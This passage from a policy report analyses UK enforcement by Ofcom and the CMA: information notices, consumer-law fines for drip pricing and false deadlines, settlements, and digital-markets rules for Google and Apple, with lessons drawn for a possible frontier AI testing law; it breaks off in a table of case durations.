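A frontier AI developer would probably have more to gain from silence than a pornography site would, because the developer's answers might contain the only evidence of a breach. If its records showed that a model had failed an important safety test, handing them over could give a regulator that had only a suspicion a strong case. A small fixed fine would do little to encourage an honest answer. A daily penalty that continued until the developer answered would work better, provided the regulator could collect it.

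Parliament could also let the regulator draw conclusions when a company fails to provide information. The OSA already does this in a limited way, by presuming that children are likely to access a service if its provider has skipped the children's access assessment. A testing law could similarly treat a model as high-risk if its developer withheld the test results. Developers would then benefit less from withholding results, but the regulator would still not have them.

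### Did the penalties produce answers?

Euro Car Parks is the clearest case in which the threat of a fine worked. The company ignored every approach from the CMA for three months, then began answering about two weeks after the CMA proposed a fine. The CMA still imposed the fine after it had the information, partly to deter other companies.

The evidence from Ofcom's cases is weaker. Youngtek and Itai Tech answered late, but it is unclear whether the prospect of a fine prompted them. If AVS's 60 days of daily penalties were for failing to answer, the penalties did not produce a satisfactory response in that time. The available accounts do not show whether Ofcom got its answers from Kick, 8579 LLC, Im.ge or the provider of Xgroovy. Cybernews reports no daily penalty for Cyberitic, which might mean that the company had answered by the end of November or that Ofcom no longer needed the information.

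Several providers changed their websites while ignoring Ofcom's questions. The provider of Xgroovy added age checks, but Ofcom still fined it for not responding. Web Prime and the provider of Porntrex blocked UK visitors but still had to answer Ofcom's questions. In such cases Ofcom could achieve much of what it wanted without the information, because it could check the sites itself.

A body testing frontier AI would not benefit in the same way if a developer withdrew its existing products from the UK. It would still know nothing about the developer's next model, which could affect people in Britain even if it were never offered there. Ofcom's success in getting websites to change is therefore poor evidence that its penalties would secure access to a model.

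The timing of the fines also limits what they can achieve. Ofcom fined Fapello's operator for ignoring its notice only when it imposed the safety fine, nearly seven months after sending the notice. Daily penalties could begin only after that, when the main investigation was already over. An answer could no longer help Ofcom decide the case, though a name would still have helped it collect the money. The CMA fined Euro Car Parks 97 days after the deadline, before deciding whether to open a consumer-law investigation.

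### Challenging a notice in court

Larger companies have sometimes contested information notices openly. Ryanair is challenging notices the CMA issued while investigating the airline's mandatory fees for adults to sit beside their children. According to *Fasten Your Seatbelts* (2026), an article by the law firm Lewis Silkin, Ryanair asked the court on 6 August to excuse it from parts of the notices and to stop the CMA from penalising it while the case continued.

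The court refused four days later, so Ryanair still had to comply or risk a penalty. The court had listed a full hearing for 24 to 26 November, but no result appears to have emerged by early December. Two other claimants raised some of the same arguments and persuaded the court to keep their names secret for now. Euro Car Parks had failed to get similar protection, but it wanted to censor a regulator's final decision, whereas these claimants wanted anonymity in ongoing court proceedings.

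Lewis Silkin points out that a business can face penalties for not answering a notice while it is still challenging it. That rule would be especially important in a testing regime, because if a court challenge automatically suspended the duty to answer, a developer could release its model before the judge ruled. The refusal in Ryanair's case and the failure of the large platforms' challenges to Ofcom's notices are encouraging for regulators. But none of these cases involved a demand to test an unreleased product, and a court might be more willing to pause a notice that put a developer's most valuable trade secrets at risk.

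### Criminal penalties

The OSA makes it a crime to ignore an information notice or to knowingly or recklessly give Ofcom false information. Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for its response. That manager can be prosecuted for failing to take all reasonable steps to prevent an offence, and jailed for up to two years.

The DMCC Act relies more on fines when a company merely fails to answer. But in digital markets investigations, it is a crime to destroy or falsify information that the CMA has demanded, or to give false answers knowingly or recklessly. The CMA's final notice in the Euro Car Parks case sets out only civil remedies. The CMA can recover an unpaid fine as a debt with interest, and seek a court order if a company disobeys its directions.

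Neither regulator appears to have prosecuted anyone over an information notice under these laws. Ofcom considered criminal proceedings against the suicide forum's provider but concluded in July 2026 that it could not bring them. The threat of prosecuting a named manager might be more effective against a frontier developer with an office in London than against an anonymous operator abroad, but no case has yet tested this.

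No fine for a false answer has been reported under either regime, either. All the fines described here were for missing or late answers, which are much easier to prove. A regulator would need independent evidence, such as its own tests or a whistleblower, to show that a developer had left a worrying result out of its test records. The CMA faced a small version of this problem when it fined Euro Car Parks, because it was still reviewing the company's answers. It reserved the right to act if they proved incomplete or misleading.

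## How has the CMA used its new power to fine companies for breaking consumer law?

The CMA has fined six companies a total of £11.85 million for breaking consumer law since it gained the power to do so in April 2025. All six admitted the breach and gave up their right to appeal. The CMA has mostly dealt with companies that cooperated once it had opened a case, whereas many of the services Ofcom pursued ignored it or left the UK.

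### How the CMA found its first cases

The CMA looked for offenders without waiting for complaints. Between April and November 2025 it reviewed more than 400 businesses in 19 sectors, mainly to check whether they showed customers the full price. It used AI tools for part of this work. On 18 November the CMA announced that it had found possible problems in 14 of the sectors and was investigating eight businesses: the AA and BSM driving schools, the ticket resale sites StubHub UK and viagogo, the retailers Wayfair, Appliances Direct and Marks Electrical, and Gold's Gym.

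Most of the eight cases concerned drip pricing, which means showing a low price first and adding compulsory charges later. The others concerned false deadlines on special offers, or optional extras that websites added to customers' baskets by default.

The CMA also sent advisory letters to 100 other businesses, telling them to review their fees and sales tactics or risk enforcement. It does not name the recipients, so a company that corrects its website after a letter pays nothing and gets no bad publicity. The CMA can reach many businesses this way with little effort, but outsiders can't tell how many of them changed anything. According to Lewis Silkin's *Drip Pricing* (2026), the CMA says many businesses have improved their pricing practices, but it is still finding some that fall short.

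In the first year of its new powers, the CMA investigated 14 businesses, sent 157 advisory and warning letters, and issued 46 information notices. The 14 were the original eight, the software company Adobe, and five businesses that the CMA suspected of misleading customers with online reviews: Autotrader, Feefo, Dignity, Just Eat and Pasta Evangelists.

In October 2026, Emma Cochrane, who runs the CMA's consumer protection work, put the total at 20 cases (*Direct consumer enforcement*, Cochrane, 2026). The six new cases were against Ryanair, Euro Car Parks, Microsoft, Virgin Atlantic, Trainline and Red Driving School. On 18 November the CMA opened three more, against Bannatyne Health Club, Caledonian Leisure and the travel website Secret Escapes. Of these 23 cases, seven have settled, viagogo has received a provisional decision, and the other 15 appear to be still open.

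### The AA and BSM driving schools

The AA owns both driving schools, so the CMA dealt with its two investigations in one decision, on 15 April 2026. It was the first fine under the new powers for breaking consumer law itself. (The CMA had already fined Euro Car Parks for ignoring an information notice.)

Both schools charged a compulsory £3 booking fee. The CMA found that between April and December 2025 their websites left this fee out of the price they first showed. New customers saw the full price only at checkout, after choosing lessons and times and entering personal details. Returning customers saw the fee earlier, but separately from the lesson price, and saw the total only on the next page.

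A one-hour lesson costs roughly £36 to £40, so the fee added about 8% at most. That is enough to make one school look cheaper than another when it isn't, especially to a learner who has already spent ten minutes choosing times.

The CMA set the fine at £7 million and then took off 40% because the AA had admitted the breach and settled early:

$$£7{,}000{,}000 \times (1 - 0.40) = £4{,}200{,}000$$

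It also ordered the AA to return more than £760,000 to over 80,000 learners, which brought the total cost to almost £5 million. The average refund was about £9, or three booking fees. Learners did not have to claim, because the AA had to write to each of them and refund the card they had used, or send a cheque if that was impossible.

If each refund equalled the fee, the AA had charged the fee about 250,000 times, and the fine after the discount came to nearly £17 for every £3 the company had collected.

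The CMA later published its final decision with the confidential parts removed. Macfarlanes' *The price isn't right* explains that other businesses can now see how the CMA applied the new pricing rules and set the penalty. Rivals have usually been able to learn much less from Ofcom's supervision of large platforms.

### The other fines

The table lists all six fines. For the three October cases, the amounts before discount are calculated from the 40% reduction the CMA announced.

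| Company | Date in 2026 | Breach | Fine before discount | Fine after discount | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA (including BSM) | 15 April | Left a compulsory booking fee out of the first price | £7 million | £4.2 million | Over £760,000 |
| Marks Electrical | 15 June | Added paid services to baskets without customers' consent | £1.2 million | £720,000 | About £600,000 |
| StubHub UK | 23 June | Added compulsory delivery and service fees at the end of checkout | £1.482 million | £889,200 | Over £590,000 |
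| Wayfair | 14 October | Advertised one-day deals that did not end on time | £8 million | £4.8 million | None |
| Appliances Direct | 14 October | Used false countdowns and opted customers into paid extras | £2 million | £1.2 million | About £432,000 |
| Gold's Gym | 14 October | Did not show the joining fee clearly in the total price | £75,000 | £45,000 | £9,220 |

The penalties range from a few weeks' takings for a small business to several million pounds. Gold's Gym, a franchise with four gyms in London, owes its 726 affected customers either £10 or £50 each. The maximum fine for any business is at least £300,000, so even before the discount, Gold's Gym's penalty was at most a quarter of what the CMA could have imposed.

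Wayfair received the largest fine, but the CMA did not order it to refund customers. The CMA found that Wayfair's website had used countdown timers and slogans such as "Here Today, Gone Tomorrow" for products that often stayed at the same price, or a lower one, after the deadline. BCLP's *CMA Uses New Consumer Powers To Fine Firms £6 Million* (2026) suggests that the CMA may have ordered no refunds because it is hard to work out how much a false deadline costs a customer. For example, someone who hurried to buy a sofa might have bought it without the deadline.

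The Appliances Direct case supports that explanation. The company had also used false countdowns, but the CMA ordered refunds only for the extras customers had not agreed to buy, where each person's loss is simply what they paid.

#### Why the published totals differ

The six fines add up to £11,854,200. On 14 October the CMA published two different totals, "over £11.8 million" from Cochrane and more than £12 million in the press release. The second figure probably includes the £473,000 fine on Euro Car Parks, which would bring the total to £12.33 million.

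In June, after the first three decisions, the CMA had reported fines "exceeding £5.7 million". Those three fines come to £5.81 million without Euro Car Parks and £6.28 million with it, so the CMA seems to have changed what it counts. Euro Car Parks has appealed, so £11.85 million is the better figure for uncontested fines.

The law firms mostly repeat one of the two totals, but Lewis Silkin's *Deal Or No Deal?* (2026) attributes more than £12 million to the cases settled before October and lists October's £6 million separately. Adding the two gives more than £18 million, about 50% more than the CMA had imposed.

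The refund figures are less confusing. Those in the table add up to about £2.39 million, which matches the CMA's "nearly £2.4 million". The only real discrepancy is over Marks Electrical's refunds. Lewis Silkin's *Another costly penalty as CMA continues its drip pricing crackdown* (2026) gives £620,000, whereas Geldards' *The CMA means business* gives about £600,000 for nearly 40,000 customers. The lower figure is a better fit with both the CMA's running total and its estimate of about £15 per customer.

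The CMA has settled seven cases but imposed only six fines because it counts the AA and BSM as two investigations.

### What each side gives up in a settlement

A company that settles must admit the breach, agree to pay a penalty, accept a shorter procedure for the rest of the case, and give up its right to challenge the decision. All six companies received the maximum discount of 40%.

Suppose that a company cares only about money, that fighting the case costs nothing, and that the CMA would impose the same fine and refunds if it won. Let $F$ be the fine before the discount, $R$ the refunds and $p$ the chance that the CMA wins. Settling costs $0.6F + R$, and fighting costs $p(F + R)$ on average. Fighting is therefore cheaper only when:

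$$p < \frac{0.6F + R}{F + R}$$

For the AA, this works out as:

$$p < \frac{4.2 + 0.76}{7 + 0.76} \approx 64\%$$

So the AA would have needed at least a 36% chance of winning to make fighting worthwhile, and more after legal costs. Its websites had shown the wrong price to tens of thousands of people over eight months, so it is hard to see what defence would have given it those odds. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a court would uphold the finding of a breach but reduce the fine, which would make fighting a little more attractive.

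Publicity can also encourage or discourage a company from settling. Mayer Brown's *The Price Customers See Upfront Should Be The Price They Pay* (2026) advises companies to weigh the discount against the harm of publicly admitting that they broke the law. But a company that fights and loses also gets bad publicity, and probably more of it.

The discounts in the six cases came to about £7.9 million, but they cost the CMA nothing because it passes all fines to the Treasury. Settling saved the CMA staff time and got customers their refunds sooner, so its officials have good reasons to settle even when they would probably win.

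When the CMA settles a case, it loses the chance of a court ruling. The decision sets out the CMA's own reading of the law, and the company has promised not to dispute it. Other businesses may follow that reading, even though no judge has approved it.

A CMA settlement is still much firmer than the promises Ofcom accepted from X without finding a breach. The AA admitted a breach, and if a company disobeys the CMA's directions after settling, the CMA can fine it again, by up to 5% of its global turnover, and add daily penalties.

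A frontier AI testing law could copy the discount, but it would probably have to require a developer that had withheld a model to provide it before getting the discount. This is an inference from the CMA's cases, where the breaches were over or easy to stop, so a quick fine and refunds resolved them. A discounted fine alone would not resolve a case in which the developer was still withholding the model.

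### Viagogo contests its case

Of the first eight investigations, only the one into viagogo remains open. On 19 November 2026 the CMA (2026) announced a provisional decision that viagogo had used drip pricing, by adding compulsory costs such as taxes and booking fees late in the checkout. It was the first time the CMA had reached this stage with a company that had not asked for settlement talks.

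The allegations cover three versions of the website, and the dates differ in an interesting way:

| Website | Period in the provisional decision |
|---|---|
| viagogo.co.uk | 6 April to 29 December 2025 |
| viagogo.com | 6 April 2025 to at least 29 July 2026 |
| viagogo.com/ww | 6 April 2025 to the date of the decision |

The end date for the British address suggests that viagogo changed it about six weeks after the CMA opened the case. StubHub UK stopped adding the fees sooner, by 7 December. But if the CMA is right, UK fans who used viagogo's international address were still seeing incomplete prices a year after the investigation began, so a company can apparently fix the website a regulator is most likely to check and leave another unchanged.

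Viagogo has not publicly set out a defence. In LBC's *Viagogo may have broken hidden fees rules, says provisional CMA finding*, a Viagogo spokeswoman said the company had engaged constructively and was cooperating fully, and pointed out that the CMA had made no final findings. The American company StubHub Holdings owns Viagogo but has no connection to StubHub UK.

Viagogo has also held out against the CMA before. According to the CMA's *Secondary ticketing websites*, three of viagogo's competitors formally promised in April 2018 to change their practices. The CMA, which could not yet impose fines itself, obtained a court order against viagogo that November.

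Viagogo can now reply in writing, inspect the CMA's evidence and attend a hearing. Three people will make the final decision. One may be the official who has led the investigation, but the other two must have had no part in it. If they find a breach, viagogo can appeal to a court.

No case has yet gone through those steps, so nobody knows how often the final group will disagree with the investigators, or whether judges will accept how the CMA interprets the new pricing rules and calculates fines. Euro Car Parks' appeal and Ryanair's court challenge won't settle these questions, since both are about information notices.

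#### What happened when Emma Sleep fought

The nearest example of a contested case comes from the old system. The CMA took the mattress company Emma Sleep to court in 2024 over discount claims, countdown timers and messages about high demand. Mondaq's *UK Consumer Law Revolution* describes one message claiming that people had viewed a mattress 6,458 times in 24 hours, on a day when Emma sold seven.

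In May 2026 Emma admitted that some of its timers, discount claims and demand messages had broken the law, and agreed to a court order restricting their use. Another part of the case was about "was/now" pricing, where a shop shows a reduced price next to a higher earlier one. The court ruled that the method the CMA wanted businesses to follow was unworkable, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA Announces Three More Consumer Protection Settlements* (2026), and the CMA withdrew its earlier guidance.

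When a well-advised company fought the CMA, the CMA was right about some of the company's conduct but wrong about an important rule. The CMA's unbroken run of settlements since April 2026 is therefore weak evidence that courts would uphold all its legal positions.

### Did the CMA choose easy opponents?

The CMA had said it would start with the worst and most obvious breaches. Mondaq's *CMA launches first investigations under its new consumer protection regime* summarises its priorities for the first 12 months: sales practices that prey on vulnerable people, objectively false information, fees hidden until late in a purchase, and plainly unfair contract terms. The CMA also chose conduct that it said had been illegal for years, because regulations from 2008 already banned leaving compulsory charges out of a headline price.

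The CMA had good reasons to begin this way. A company has little reason to call a fine unfair when the rule it broke is more than 15 years old. Evidence is easy to collect from a website, and customers get their refunds quickly. The CMA could also test its new procedures on cases it was unlikely to lose, and publish decisions for other businesses to follow.

Most of the companies the CMA fined also have a business in Britain that they could not easily abandon. The AA, for example, can't geoblock the UK. But the CMA fined foreign companies too, including Wayfair, which is American, and Ticketbis, the Spanish company that runs StubHub UK. Both settled, and together they account for 48% of the money. They seem to differ from the companies in Ofcom's cases in that they wanted to keep selling to British customers and could obey the law without giving up much revenue.

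#### The criticism from MPs

Critics say the CMA has chosen small cases. Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Commons business committee (not the lawyer who acts for 4chan), called the CMA's fines "extremely small" at a hearing on 3 November 2026. He cited an estimate that consumers suffer £70 billion of harm across the economy. The BIST Committee's *Black Fraud-Day*, published on 27 November, criticised the CMA for opening just 20 investigations in 18 months and called for higher penalties within a year.

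The committee also cited research estimating consumers' losses from misleading pricing alone at £10.6 billion. The CMA's fines total about 0.1% of that. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the CMA fined only six companies and thousands caused the losses. The low percentage is better evidence that the CMA has brought few cases than that each fine was too low.

A fairer way to judge the size of a fine is to compare it with what the company gained. Take the refund $R$ as a rough measure of the gain, and let $q$ be the chance that the CMA catches the company and makes it pay both the fine after discount, $F$, and the refund. The breach is profitable on average if:

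$$q < \frac{R}{F + R}$$

A company in the AA's position would profit from the breach unless it expected the CMA to have a chance of about 15% or more of catching it. For a company in Marks Electrical's position, the threshold is about 45%. In November 2025 the CMA investigated eight businesses and sent letters to 100, so only about 7% of the businesses it had concerns about faced a possible fine at that point.

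These thresholds are probably too high. Refunds overstate the gain, because customers received something for their money and the AA could legally have charged £3 more for its lessons. The calculation also leaves out legal costs and embarrassment. Still, the fines look too small to support the claim by Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, that "it will never pay to break the law". For that to be true, a company would have to expect a much larger fine or a much greater risk of being caught.

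The CMA has returned to two of its first sectors, driving schools and gyms. It is investigating Red Driving School and Bannatyne over pricing, having already opened cases against the AA and Gold's Gym and sent advisory letters to companies in both sectors. It has made no finding against Red or Bannatyne, and it isn't clear whether either received a letter. If it finds breaches, that would suggest that publicity about one company's case doesn't reliably change its competitors' behaviour.

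MPs could also complain about which practices the CMA has left alone. Much of the committee's evidence concerned fake discounts. Research by the consumer group Which?, for example, found that only one in five Black Friday offers in 2025 was genuine. Those sales took place before the first fine, so they cannot show that the fines failed to deter anyone. But none of the six decisions concerned an inflated "was" price, the issue that caused the CMA trouble in the Emma Sleep case. The CMA seems to have put off tackling a common and costly practice because the law was harder to apply.

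#### Have the cases become harder?

The CMA's choices look more like a sensible order of work than an attempt to avoid difficult opponents. The first group of cases included Viagogo, despite its history of resistance. The later cases involve larger companies and less obvious breaches. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CMA Announces Three Further Consumer Protection Infringement Decisions* (2026) describes investigations of Adobe's fees for ending a contract early and Ryanair's charge for adults to sit next to their children.

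The Microsoft case comes closest to AI. The CMA is examining how the company told customers about changes to their Microsoft 365 subscriptions, including the addition of its AI assistant, Copilot. The CMA does not need to test the AI model to decide the case.

The CMA has not yet published a provisional decision on any of these larger companies, so it has shown that it will investigate powerful companies but not that it can win a case against them.

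A frontier AI regulator probably could not start with easy cases. This is an inference. There are only a few frontier developers, most have ample money for lawyers, and a new testing law would have no long-established rules for them to have obviously broken. The regulator's first case might be as hard as viagogo's, and it would not yet have settled any others.

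## What has the CMA done with its powers over the largest digital firms?

The CMA has imposed three binding rules under the digital markets regime, all on Google's search engine. It does not appear to have investigated or fined anyone for breaking one. The consumer part of the DMCC Act led to six fines over a similar period, but most of that consumer law already existed. In digital markets, the CMA had to designate each company and then write rules for it before it could enforce any.

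The companies in this regime are large and American, like many frontier AI developers, and Google is a frontier developer itself.

### How long did the first binding rule take?

The CMA opened its investigation of Google's search and search advertising on 14 January 2025 and designated the company on 10 October, according to the CMA's *Google's general search and search advertising services*. More than 90% of UK searches take place on Google. The other big case covers Apple's and Google's mobile platforms, meaning their operating systems, app stores and browsers. The CMA opened that investigation on 23 January 2025 and designated both companies on 22 October, according to its *Apple’s mobile platform*. Together they supply the platform on at least 90% of UK mobile devices.

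The CMA met its nine-month deadline in each case, and the delays came afterwards. It had originally hoped to impose the first rules at about the same time as the designations, according to Mondaq's *The CMA's SMS Investigations Into Apple And Google*. Instead it proposed four rules for Google search on 28 January 2026 and imposed the first of them on 3 June. The designation took 269 days and the rule another 236:

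$$269 + 236 = 505 \text{ days}$$

The CMA then gave Google nine months to make all the changes, although it expected important parts sooner. Google therefore has until March 2027 to comply fully, more than two years after the case began.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act is quicker at this stage because the Act itself contains the main obligations. The European Commission designated Google in September 2023, and Google had to comply by 7 March 2024, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). But the Commission was not satisfied with Google's plans for complying with two of the obligations, and took until July 2026 to specify exactly what Google had to do.

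This seems to imply that a frontier AI testing law should itself require developers to provide access, rather than leave a regulator to write that duty for one developer at a time. The regulator would still need time to settle details such as which versions of a model to test and for how long.

The table shows what has followed the UK designations.

| Measure | Company | Formally proposed | Position in early December 2026 |
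|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers' control over AI use of their content | Google | 28 January 2026 | Imposed on 3 June; full compliance due in March 2027 |
| Fair ranking of search results | Google | 28 January 2026 | Imposed on 17 June; compliance due on 17 December |
| Transfer of users' search data | Google | 28 January 2026 | Imposed on 17 June; compliance due since 17 September |
| Choice of search service | Google | 28 January 2026, revised 23 September | Decision expected by the end of the year |
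| App review, app ranking and use of developers' data | Apple and Google | 10 February 2026 | Voluntary commitments since 1 April |
| Developers' requests for access to iPhone features | Apple | 10 February 2026 | Voluntary commitment since 1 April |
| Letting apps direct customers to other ways to pay | Apple and Google | 30 June 2026 | No decision reported |
| Access to contactless payment technology | Apple | 20 October 2026 | Consultation closed; no decision reported |
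| Rival browser engines, and access for connected devices | Apple | Not yet | Planned |

Microsoft may be the next firm the CMA designates. In June 2025 the CMA (2025) put off considering any further designation case until early 2026 to concentrate on its existing ones. It has since investigated Microsoft's business software, separately from the consumer-law case about Microsoft 365 subscriptions. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) of 16 October would designate the company, and the deadline for a final decision is 13 February 2027.

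### What must Google change in search?

The publisher rule deals directly with AI. Google's AI Overviews answer a search with a summary drawn from other people's websites, so a reader may never visit those sites. Google must now let publishers keep their content out of such features, and must credit the content it does use with clear links. After the consultation, the CMA also gave publishers the right to keep their content out of fine-tuning, further training that adapts an existing AI model. Google must also publish a compliance report every six months for the first year.

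The rule does not make Google pay publishers, but it is meant to give them bargaining power by letting them withhold their content from the AI features without leaving Google search. That will probably help a national newspaper more than a small website, whose content matters little to Google. The CMA has said it may bring forward further measures if publishers still don't get fair value. The British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction* welcomes the decision, but its title suggests that rights holders hoped for more.

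Under the fair ranking rule, Google must rank its unpaid results by objective criteria that do not discriminate between businesses. It must also warn businesses about significant changes and deal with their complaints. Outsiders will find this rule harder to check, because a shop that drops to the second page of results can't easily tell whether Google treated it unfairly or just improved its algorithm.

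The data rule lets people send their Google search history to another company, such as a rewards scheme. Google already offered a tool for this in the UK, so the immediate change is small, but the CMA points out that Google is now legally required to offer it, so Google can no longer withdraw it at will.

The CMA worked with Google while writing these rules. The *Publisher CR final decision* says the CMA discussed Google's plans for the new controls with the company while it was still considering consultation responses. It also held roundtables with affected businesses and civil society groups. Working with Google makes sense because its engineers know better than the CMA what is feasible, but it also gives the company influence over its own rules. The publisher rule is some reassurance, because the CMA made it stricter than first proposed by adding a right to opt out of fine-tuning.

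The rule on choosing a search service took longer, partly because people had begun to search with AI assistants like ChatGPT and Perplexity, and the CMA had to revise its January proposal to take account of them. Under the revised version, Google would have to ask Android and Chrome users which search service they want when they first use the product, and again every year (CMA, 2026). Eligible AI assistants could appear on the list.

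The CMA's designation of Google covers AI Overviews and the chatbot-like AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant, according to News Anyway's *CMA weighs responses on Google search choice screens* (2026). The CMA is keeping that scope under review.

#### Do the rules help Google's competitors?

KGI (2026), a Georgetown University institute, told the CMA that its January proposals would do little to help competing search engines. KGI thought the rules would not open up the channels through which people reach a search engine or give competitors the data they need.

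If the CMA adopts the September revision, it will partly address the point about channels, but the point about data remains valid. The UK rule lets individuals transfer their own search history, whereas the European Commission has ordered Google to share anonymised data on searches and clicks with competing search services. Google is challenging that order in court, so the UK's narrower rule may have helped the CMA avoid a similar dispute.

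### Why did the CMA accept promises on app stores?

On 10 February 2026 the CMA announced that Apple and Google had offered voluntary commitments on how they run their app stores. Both promised to review and rank apps fairly and objectively, without favouring their own. They also promised not to make unfair use of the data developers hand over when they submit an app. Apple also promised to give fair consideration to developers' requests for access to iPhone and iPad features. The CMA accepted the commitments on 1 April, after asking for comments and getting some improvements.

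The CMA's Sarah Cardell said accepting commitments offered "a practical route to swiftly address the concerns", according to Computer Weekly's *Apple and Google pledge to improve app fairness* (2026). The dates support her on speed, as the commitments took effect 50 days after the CMA published them. The publisher rule took 126 days from proposal to decision, and Google then had up to nine more months to comply.

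The weakness of the commitments is that they are not binding, so the CMA can't fine Apple or Google for breaking one. The CMA has said it would move swiftly to formal rules if that happened, but it would have to consult first, which would take about four months at the pace of the publisher rule. It could then fine the company only for breaking the new rule, not for the earlier failure.

It is also hard to measure whether a company has treated developers "fairly". The commitments X made to Ofcom at least included targets in hours and percentages. The CMA promised to monitor Apple and Google closely and publish its findings, but its late-November summary of its mobile work mentions none yet.

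Mondaq's *The United Kingdom Competition And Markets Authority Demurs From Imposing Conduct Requirements* reports that many critics found the CMA too lenient. It also describes how the CMA had earlier retreated from a proposal to let competing app stores and payment systems onto Apple and Google phones, publishing a less ambitious plan for the app stores in July 2025.

The commitments concern procedures, which Apple and Google could improve without giving up much money. None affects the commission they charge on sales in apps. The CMA has so far had to propose formal rules for changes that would reduce the companies' fees.

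Something similar may be true of frontier AI. Developers already voluntarily let UK AISI test their models, but they might be much less willing to promise to delay a profitable release until the tests are complete. This is an inference, but if it is right, it would be a reason to put any power to delay releases in the statute.

### The disputes over fees

#### Payments outside the app

Developers want to "steer" customers, meaning tell them they can pay outside the app, often at a lower price. Apple bans this in the UK and Google restricts it. On 30 June 2026, the CMA proposed that both should allow it on fair terms. It expects any fee for steered sales to be lower than the current commission, with the savings going to customers or into developers' businesses.

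The CMA had said it expected to propose measures in the first half of the year, and it did so with a day to spare. By 6 November it still had not decided, according to News Anyway's *CMA adds Katie Kapernaros to Google mobile subcommittee, replacing Martin Coleman* (2026).

Google moved first, announcing new Play Store terms on 24 June that let developers steer customers, subject to some restrictions and new fees. The terms took effect in the UK on the day the consultation opened. The CMA's plans may have influenced Google, but the changes were worldwide, and Google also faced litigation in the United States and the Digital Markets Act in Europe. The CMA is still assessing how much the new terms will help.

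#### Contactless payments on the iPhone

The dispute over contactless payments is about the iPhone's near-field communication (NFC) chip, which connects to payment terminals in shops. Since 2024 Apple has let other payment companies in the UK use the chip, but only if they sign an agreement and pay a fee. Apple takes 0.15% of payments made with virtual cards through Apple Pay, or 3p on a £20 purchase. The CMA wants Apple to give competitors access on fair terms and for a substantially lower fee.

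Apple replied that the plan would benefit companies that want to "free-ride off Apple's investments", according to The Paypers' *Apple contests CMA's iPhone NFC access proposals*. Apple also objected on privacy and security grounds. But UK Finance, which represents the major banks, says that any charge per transaction would make the remedy ineffective.

Apple has a decent argument that demand for new contactless wallets is weak. Google lets competitors use the NFC chip in Android phones for free, yet Apple points out that no new contactless wallets have appeared on Android in the UK. If Apple's fee were the only obstacle, Android should have some by now.

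But PayPal, Klarna, Curve and Vipps all launched wallets for the iPhone in the EU after the Commission made Apple open the chip. Payment companies may not think it worth building a British wallet that iPhone owners can't use. The European evidence is more relevant because it concerns the same phone, but the EU made access free, so the evidence can't show whether companies would launch wallets in the UK if they still had to pay Apple.

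### Has anyone broken a rule or gone to court?

The CMA's late November account of its work on mobile platforms reports no breach investigation, and none is publicly known in search either. This is weak evidence of how well Google behaves or how strict the CMA would be, because only the data rule's deadline had passed by early December, and that rule mostly covers a tool Google already offered.

Fines took a long time in the EU too. In July 2026, the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million for favouring its own services in search and for restricting how app developers steer Play Store users to offers elsewhere. Google had been required to comply since March 2024, 28 months earlier. If the CMA took as long after its own deadline for fair ranking, it would not fine Google until April 2029.

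There is also no sign that Apple or Google has challenged a designation or a conduct requirement in court. Neither had a strong reason to fight the designations, because they imposed no immediate requirements. The three search rules seem fairly cheap for Google to follow, at least compared with a cut in its app store fees.

That may change with the NFC rule. The Paypers' *Apple set to contest CMA tap-to-pay proposals in UK* (2026) says Apple is likely to challenge the decision in court, citing a *Financial Times* report based on unnamed sources. A payments executive has also questioned whether the CMA has enough authority to impose remedies like the Commission's.

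Apple is already fighting two large damages claims over its App Store commission in British courts, according to Mondaq's *Apple Fails In Bid To Decertify Collective Proceedings*. In October 2025, the same month as the designation, the Competition Appeal Tribunal ruled for consumers in one of them. It found that Apple had abused a dominant position and overcharged developers, who passed half of the overcharge on to their customers. Apple has asked the Court of Appeal for permission to appeal.

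These are private claims under older competition law, so they do not test the CMA's new powers. But they put pressure on Apple to lower its fees, and they led to a finding against Apple before the CMA had proposed any rules for the company.

### How much has politics influenced the CMA?

The government has openly tried to change the CMA's priorities. In January 2025, the month the CMA opened its first digital markets cases, ministers removed its chair. They also urged it to focus on economic growth. Since then, according to The Paypers, the CMA has tried to speed up its investigations, give businesses more certainty and intervene less in mergers.

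The CMA's explanations of its digital markets work also reflect the growth agenda. In its programme for mobile platforms, the CMA promises to promote "innovation, investment and growth". It justifies the steering proposal partly by the government's industrial strategy, and the NFC proposal partly by the government's plans for payments and the strength of British financial technology firms.

Government policy has probably influenced which problems the CMA tackled first, but it has not simply held the regulator back. Cheaper contactless access, for example, would help British companies such as Revolut and Monzo at Apple's expense, and ministers who want growth could easily support that.

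It is harder to say whether politics explains the choice of voluntary commitments, the smaller plan for app stores or the late start on rules. All of these came after the chair's removal and were convenient for the companies. But the CMA says it narrowed its plans because it wanted quick results and took account of what other countries were already doing. Designating three platforms and writing the first rules under a new law could also have taken longer than planned without any political pressure.

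The evidence of American influence is weaker. Apart from the dispute over the OSA, the US complaint is that digital markets laws single out American companies. The UK's thresholds do exclude most British and European firms, and the CMA has designated or proposed to designate only American ones. A law firm's article on Mondaq argues that the US government would now view such a regime "extremely negatively", and finds the CMA's rough start unsurprising. This is the firm's interpretation, and it does not establish that the US government asked for a particular concession or that the CMA made one.

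The CMA's later decisions also count against the idea that American pressure has stopped it from acting. Within nine months of announcing the app store commitments, the CMA had imposed three rules on Google, proposed new rules for Apple's and Google's app stores, and moved to designate Microsoft. Four days after the Microsoft proposal, it announced the plan to open the iPhone's NFC chip. American pressure may have made the CMA more cautious about what it proposed, but the public record isn't enough to tell whether it did.

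## Why did some cases finish in months while others did not?

The CMA fined the AA five months after opening its case. Ofcom took 13 months to reach a final decision on the suicide forum, and its investigation of X was still open after nearly 11 months. Cases tended to finish sooner when officials could see the breach on a web page, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the CMA took almost 11 months over a joining fee at four London gyms.

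### How long did the cases take?

The table measures each case from the opening of the formal investigation to the final decision on the main breach, or to 4 December 2026 if there was no decision by then. It includes all the cases in the CMA's first group, counting the AA and BSM as one, and a selection of the 41 cases Ofcom had opened by October.

| Case | Opened | Days to provisional decision | Days to final decision | How the company responded |
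|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CMA** | | | | |
| AA | 17 November 2025 | 109 | 149 | Settled |
| Marks Electrical | 17 November 2025 | 163 | 210 | Settled |
| StubHub UK | 17 November 2025 | Not known | 218 | Settled |
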